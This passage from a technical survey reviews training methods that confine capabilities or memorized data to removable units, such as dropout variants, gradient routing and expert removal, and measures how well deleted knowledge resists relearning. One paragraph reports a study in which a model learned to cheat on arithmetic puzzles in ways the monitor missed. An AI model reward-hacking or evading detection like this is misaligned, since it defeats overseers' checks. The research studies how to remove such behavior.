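The same study found that dropout made capabilities easier to separate in feed-forward layers. It had predicted the opposite, because dropout encourages redundancy. The table shows the largest gap each model reached between its drop in accuracy on code and its drop on general text, in percentage points.

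| Model | Dropout rate in training | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout made the feed-forward neurons in OPT and Galactica more specialized, since both models had dropout in those layers. This is compatible with redundancy if the copies are specialized too, and dropout did sometimes align features with single units in the toy model of superposition. But the four models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Their explanation also seems to conflict with the BERT experiment, in which one editing method worked better on models pretrained without dropout. Both results may hold, though, because editing a fact and deleting a broad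 skill are different tasks.

Redundancy can even reduce the damage a removal does. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes pruning attention heads identified as redundant using a language benchmark. The pruned models reproduced far fewer memorized passages, while their scores on that benchmark stayed about the same or improved. Deleting random heads sometimes removed even more memorized text, leaving 330 passages instead of 473 in one test on GPT-2 XL, but it severely damaged the model's general predictions.

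Heads that the model could do without on ordinary text were apparently important for reciting memorized text. A unit can therefore be redundant for one function and essential for another, which makes the second function easy to remove without losing the first. However, the same benchmark was used to select the heads and to measure the damage from removing them, so abilities it doesn't cover may have declined more.

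In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a removal method targets exactly the weights that store the information. They added personal details of invented people to language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and confined each group's details to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the information. A simple gradient method aimed at the right weights erased the details thoroughly, and the attacks mostly failed.

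This is encouraging for removal in principle, but the training kept these details out of all the other weights, so there were no copies elsewhere to miss. Boglioni and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that targeting the weights picked by current search methods does not make unlearning or editing more successful. The two findings are consistent if those searches usually pick the wrong weights or only some of the right ones.

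*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that resistance to relearning depends on whether unlearning changes the weights that matter for the forgotten data and avoids those that matter for the rest. On this account, the total distance the weights move is a misleading guide to how hard the knowledge will be to restore. A large change in the wrong weights can ruin other abilities and still leave a usable copy of the knowledge behind.

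## Training methods that keep a function in chosen units

Ordinary dropout spreads functions across units because every unit is equally likely to drop out, regardless of what the other units do or what the training example is. Other dropout masks can concentrate functions instead. Important functions gather in units that drop out less often than others. If the mask depends on the training example, what the network learns from that example can end up in units that researchers chose in advance.

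### Masks that rank the units

*Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) puts the units of one layer in a fixed order. For each mask, the method picks a random number b, keeps the first b units and drops the rest. Unit j is on with probability ρ^(j−1), where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.9, unit 1 is always on and unit 11 is on 35% of the time. As in ordinary dropout, the masks are random and don't depend on the data, but unit 11 is never on without units 1 to 10.

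In the earlier network that multiplies one input by 4 and another by 1, ordinary dropout favors rotating the hidden layer until both units have a share of 2.5. Nested dropout only ever drops the second unit, so the average squared error is the square of that unit's share. The error is 6.25 if the shares are equal, 16 if the second unit handles the stronger function, and 1 if it handles the weaker one. Training therefore favors putting the stronger function in the first unit and the weaker one in the second, without mixing them.

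Rippel and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple autoencoders with a linear decoder. Every best solution under nested dropout is also a best solution without it, so ordering the units does not increase the reconstruction error when all of them are on. If the units' directions are also constrained to be at right angles, only one solution remains. In that solution, unit 1 represents the direction in which the data vary most, unit 2 represents the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In an ordinary autoencoder, any mixture of these directions across the units works equally well.

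The units in this ordered solution are not copies, so unit 1 has no backup. But they are ordered by how much each direction helps to reconstruct the data, not by subject. Deleting the last units removes the least important information, which is useful for compression but rarely matches a capability someone wants to remove. *Variational Nested Dropout* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2021) later let the network learn the drop rates during training, but this still ranks units by importance.

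*Targeted dropout* prepares a network for pruning. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, repeat three steps throughout training:

1. Rank the weights by absolute size.
2. Mark the smallest ones, for example the bottom 75%.
3. Drop each marked weight with a fixed probability, such as 50%, and update the weights that remain.

Because the dropping is random, a small weight can still grow if it proves useful. After training, the researchers permanently delete the smallest weights.

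Gomez and colleagues explain the effect with a network made of two separate halves, each of which can produce the right output alone. The network averages their outputs, so each half is a backup for the other. If only one half is subject to dropout, the noise from dropout corrupts the average, and training reduces the error by shrinking that half's contribution toward zero, which removes the backup.

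One test used small photographs and networks with ten hidden units. Deleting the smallest 75% of the weights reduced accuracy from 38.1% to 26.1% after ordinary training, but accuracy stayed at 40.1% after targeted dropout. A much larger network, ResNet-32, could lose 99% of its weights with a drop in accuracy of less than 4%.

These results show that the surviving weights are sufficient. They don't rule out copies among the deleted weights, although the example with two halves suggests such copies would fade. Targeted dropout also doesn't make a single function easier to remove. It forces everything the network does into fewer weights, which may well increase mixing between functions.

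### Masks tied to the training examples

A mask can keep one kind of learning in chosen units only if it depends on the data. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used such a mask for memorization. They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels. A network can reliably reproduce those labels only by memorizing them.

In an ordinary image classifier, researchers had to delete an average of 5.1 units to change the network's answer for a mislabeled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. But the units were scattered over many layers. The researchers then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it only on correctly labeled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

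*Example-tied dropout* directs memorization into chosen units. Some units are always on. Each training example also has its own small set of extra units, which are on whenever that example comes up. After training, the researchers switch off all the extra units.

| Images | Wrong labels reproduced, before → after | Accuracy on correctly labeled training images, before → after | Accuracy on new images, before → after |
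|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The remaining 3.1% on photographs is close to what chance would produce. The network gets 17.3% of new images wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong label about 2% of the time. Little memorization therefore seems active outside the chosen units. The correctly labeled images that the network stopped classifying correctly were mostly ambiguous or unusual, so it had probably memorized them too.

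The network memorized more outside the chosen units when it had more units there. As the share of units that were always on rose from 10% to 60%, the share of wrong labels the network still gave after the deletion rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. Accuracy on correctly labeled images also rose, from 86.9% to 95.0%.

A network with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels, so dropout did not prevent memorization. The comparison doesn't show how hard the memorized labels would be to remove, because that network had no chosen units to delete.

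Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, extended the idea to passages that appear repeatedly in a language model's training data. In their small-scale experiments, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were always on, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each passage's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was on. The same sinks were therefore on every time a passage was repeated, whereas ordinary dropout would have chosen a new random set.

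The proposed explanation relies on forgetting. Training on other texts partly overwrites a memorized passage in the shared neurons before the passage comes up again. The passage's sink neurons are off for most other texts, so they keep more of it. Once they reproduce the passage well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from.

The small model trained on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times and 20,000 stories seen once. After ordinary training, its prediction error on the repeated stories was close to zero. Deleting the sinks raised that error to about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorized the stories, while predictions on new stories remained about as good as with ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in prediction error between repeated and new stories.

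That leaves as much as half of the gap, so some memorization probably remained in the shared neurons. The method also depends on recognizing when a passage repeats. It still worked when 10% of the repeated passages had the wrong identification number, but it isolated memorization much less well when 50% did.

### Masks on learning instead of activity

*Gradient routing* leaves every unit on and controls which units learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace a unit's output h with

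m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h),

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the training correction on its way back. The output is h whether the mask m is 1 or 0. If m is 0, however, the current example can't change the weights that produced h. To remove a capability, the researchers add new neurons to some layers and train the model from scratch. On selected words in the data to forget, they slow or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers. Afterward, they delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on the data to keep.

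Their clearest test for copies used an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Training on the digits 0 to 4 could update only the top half of this code, and training on 5 to 9 only the bottom half. An L1 penalty on the code encouraged the halves to specialize. The researchers then trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the bottom half alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 successfully but produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4.

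This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because deleting the top half would show only that the original decoder did not use any copy in the bottom half. A new decoder can learn to use whatever information is there. The result is also not trivial, because codes learned from one set of digits normally contain enough information to reconstruct the other set.

The results for language models were more mixed. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). After the model was fine-tuned on general text and then retrained on two virology documents, its error was still 0.18 higher than before on virology but only 0.03 higher on general text. Some virology knowledge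 was apparently specific to the chosen neurons, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that this dependence is a general weakness of blocking corrections. When they restricted repeated stories to chosen neurons in this way, the model predicted new stories worse even before any deletion, because the other neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the chosen neurons did more harm the longer the model had trained, because the chosen neurons had always been on and the others had adapted to their output. Dropout was meant to prevent this co-adaptation, and sinks avoid it because each one is usually off.

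*Selective gradient masking* deals with the problem by switching the chosen units off for some of the data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few neurons and attention heads in every layer and apply these rules:

| Training data | Are the chosen units on? | Does it update the chosen units? | Does it update the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as material to forget | Yes | Yes | No |
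| Labeled as material to keep | No | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other knowledge by setting the chosen units to zero after training. During training, the training rule for material the model should keep had trained the rest of the model to work without those units.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the material to forget. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. After deleting these units, they fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other articles and counted the steps until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

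| Model | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then unlearned with RMU | 50 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The filtered models provide a control that the experiments on relearning after pruning lacked. If the masked model had kept usable copies of its biology knowledge outside the chosen units, it should recover sooner than a model that had barely trained on the subject. A generally weaker model might also relearn slowly, so the researchers compared the masked model with filtered models stopped early at the same level of general performance. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model's recovery matched that of the model trained without biology articles.

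The method had drawbacks. After the deletion, the model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). Its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched that of one trained with 38% less. The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, when it matched an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. It had never learned some of the biology that deleting the chosen units seems to remove. Relaxing some of the masks made the model much better at biology before the deletion, and the deletion still removed much of that knowledge.

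Shilov and colleagues also tried data-dependent dropout, silencing every neuron and attention head except those reserved for biology whenever the text was about biology. This separated biology only about as well as leaving the biology articles out of the training data, and it used more compute. It probably did no better because the few remaining units then had to do nearly everything a biology article requires, including grammar.

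### When labels are missing

If the labels were perfect, developers could leave the unwanted data out of training. Routing is more useful when some of that data is unlabeled. Unlabeled data can update every unit, so one might expect it to create copies of the function outside the chosen units.

Cloud and colleagues propose that *absorption* limits this. Training on labeled examples first builds useful features in the chosen units. Those units also activate on similar unlabeled examples and reduce the error there, which leaves less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the same features.

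Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model retains from unlabeled text after the deletion. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to forget, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After the deletion, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest in this comparison was the one with 64 million parameters.

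Newer experiments use much larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a large core and one small removable module for each sensitive subject. When half of the training data was unlabeled, deleting the modules of an 800-million-parameter model left it as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. The corresponding figure was 85% when only the labeled data was left out of training instead. Neither figure would be near zero even with perfect removal, because general language ability helps with every subject. With complete labels, the method's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, even after fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed subjects.

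In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of incomplete labeling. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat in three ways, only one of which their monitor detected. Detected cheating updated only one of two added sets of neurons. Deleting that set reduced cheating from up to 38% of attempts to almost none. In a control without routing, both sets learned from everything, and the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the same deletion, so deleting neurons without routing was not enough.

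It is less certain that absorption explains these results. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled Spanish text changed the chosen units much more strongly than English text did. But the two languages changed the rest of the model by similar amounts, so the size of those changes doesn't explain the low leakage. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation in exploratory tests and call their evidence for absorption weak. In the arithmetic puzzles, the detected way of cheating already earned full reward, so training may have done little to encourage the undetected ways.

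If the absorption explanation is right, ordinary dropout could interfere with absorption. Whenever dropout turned off the chosen units on unlabeled data, the error would return and the rest of the network would learn from it. This fits a comparison that Cloud and colleagues made with an older design, which turns the removable module off for all unlabeled data. In that design, deleting the module did not remove the targeted knowledge unless every example was labeled.

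None of the main experiments on gradient routing varied the rate of ordinary dropout, so this prediction remains untested. Roland and colleagues came closest by switching on a randomly chosen module during some of the training on general data. This trains the core to work with or without the modules, but too much of it worsens performance. A module is never randomly switched off for data on its own subject, so the core doesn't have to replace it there. Random masks may therefore help prevent dependence on the chosen units or make it harder to keep a function inside them, depending on which data the masks are applied to.

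### Moving knowledge that has already spread

Most of these methods shape a function while the network first learns it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start instead from a trained model in which the knowledge is already spread out. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token:

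1. Find the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. Copy them into new, removable experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the original ones. The router learns to keep the two kinds of text apart.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

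The last step is necessary because copies of some hazardous knowledge remain in the original experts and in parts that step 2 never changes, such as the attention layers. The training doesn't remove these copies directly. They are supposed to fade as general training overwrites them, but this happens only partly.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general-knowledge score by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing unlearning method, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

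This rebound is much smaller, but the procedure puts the removable experts back for fine-tuning and deletes them again afterward. Any hazardous knowledge that returns can end up in those experts and be deleted with them. Someone who fine-tunes the released model doesn't have those experts, so any recovered knowledge would have to be stored in the parts that remain.
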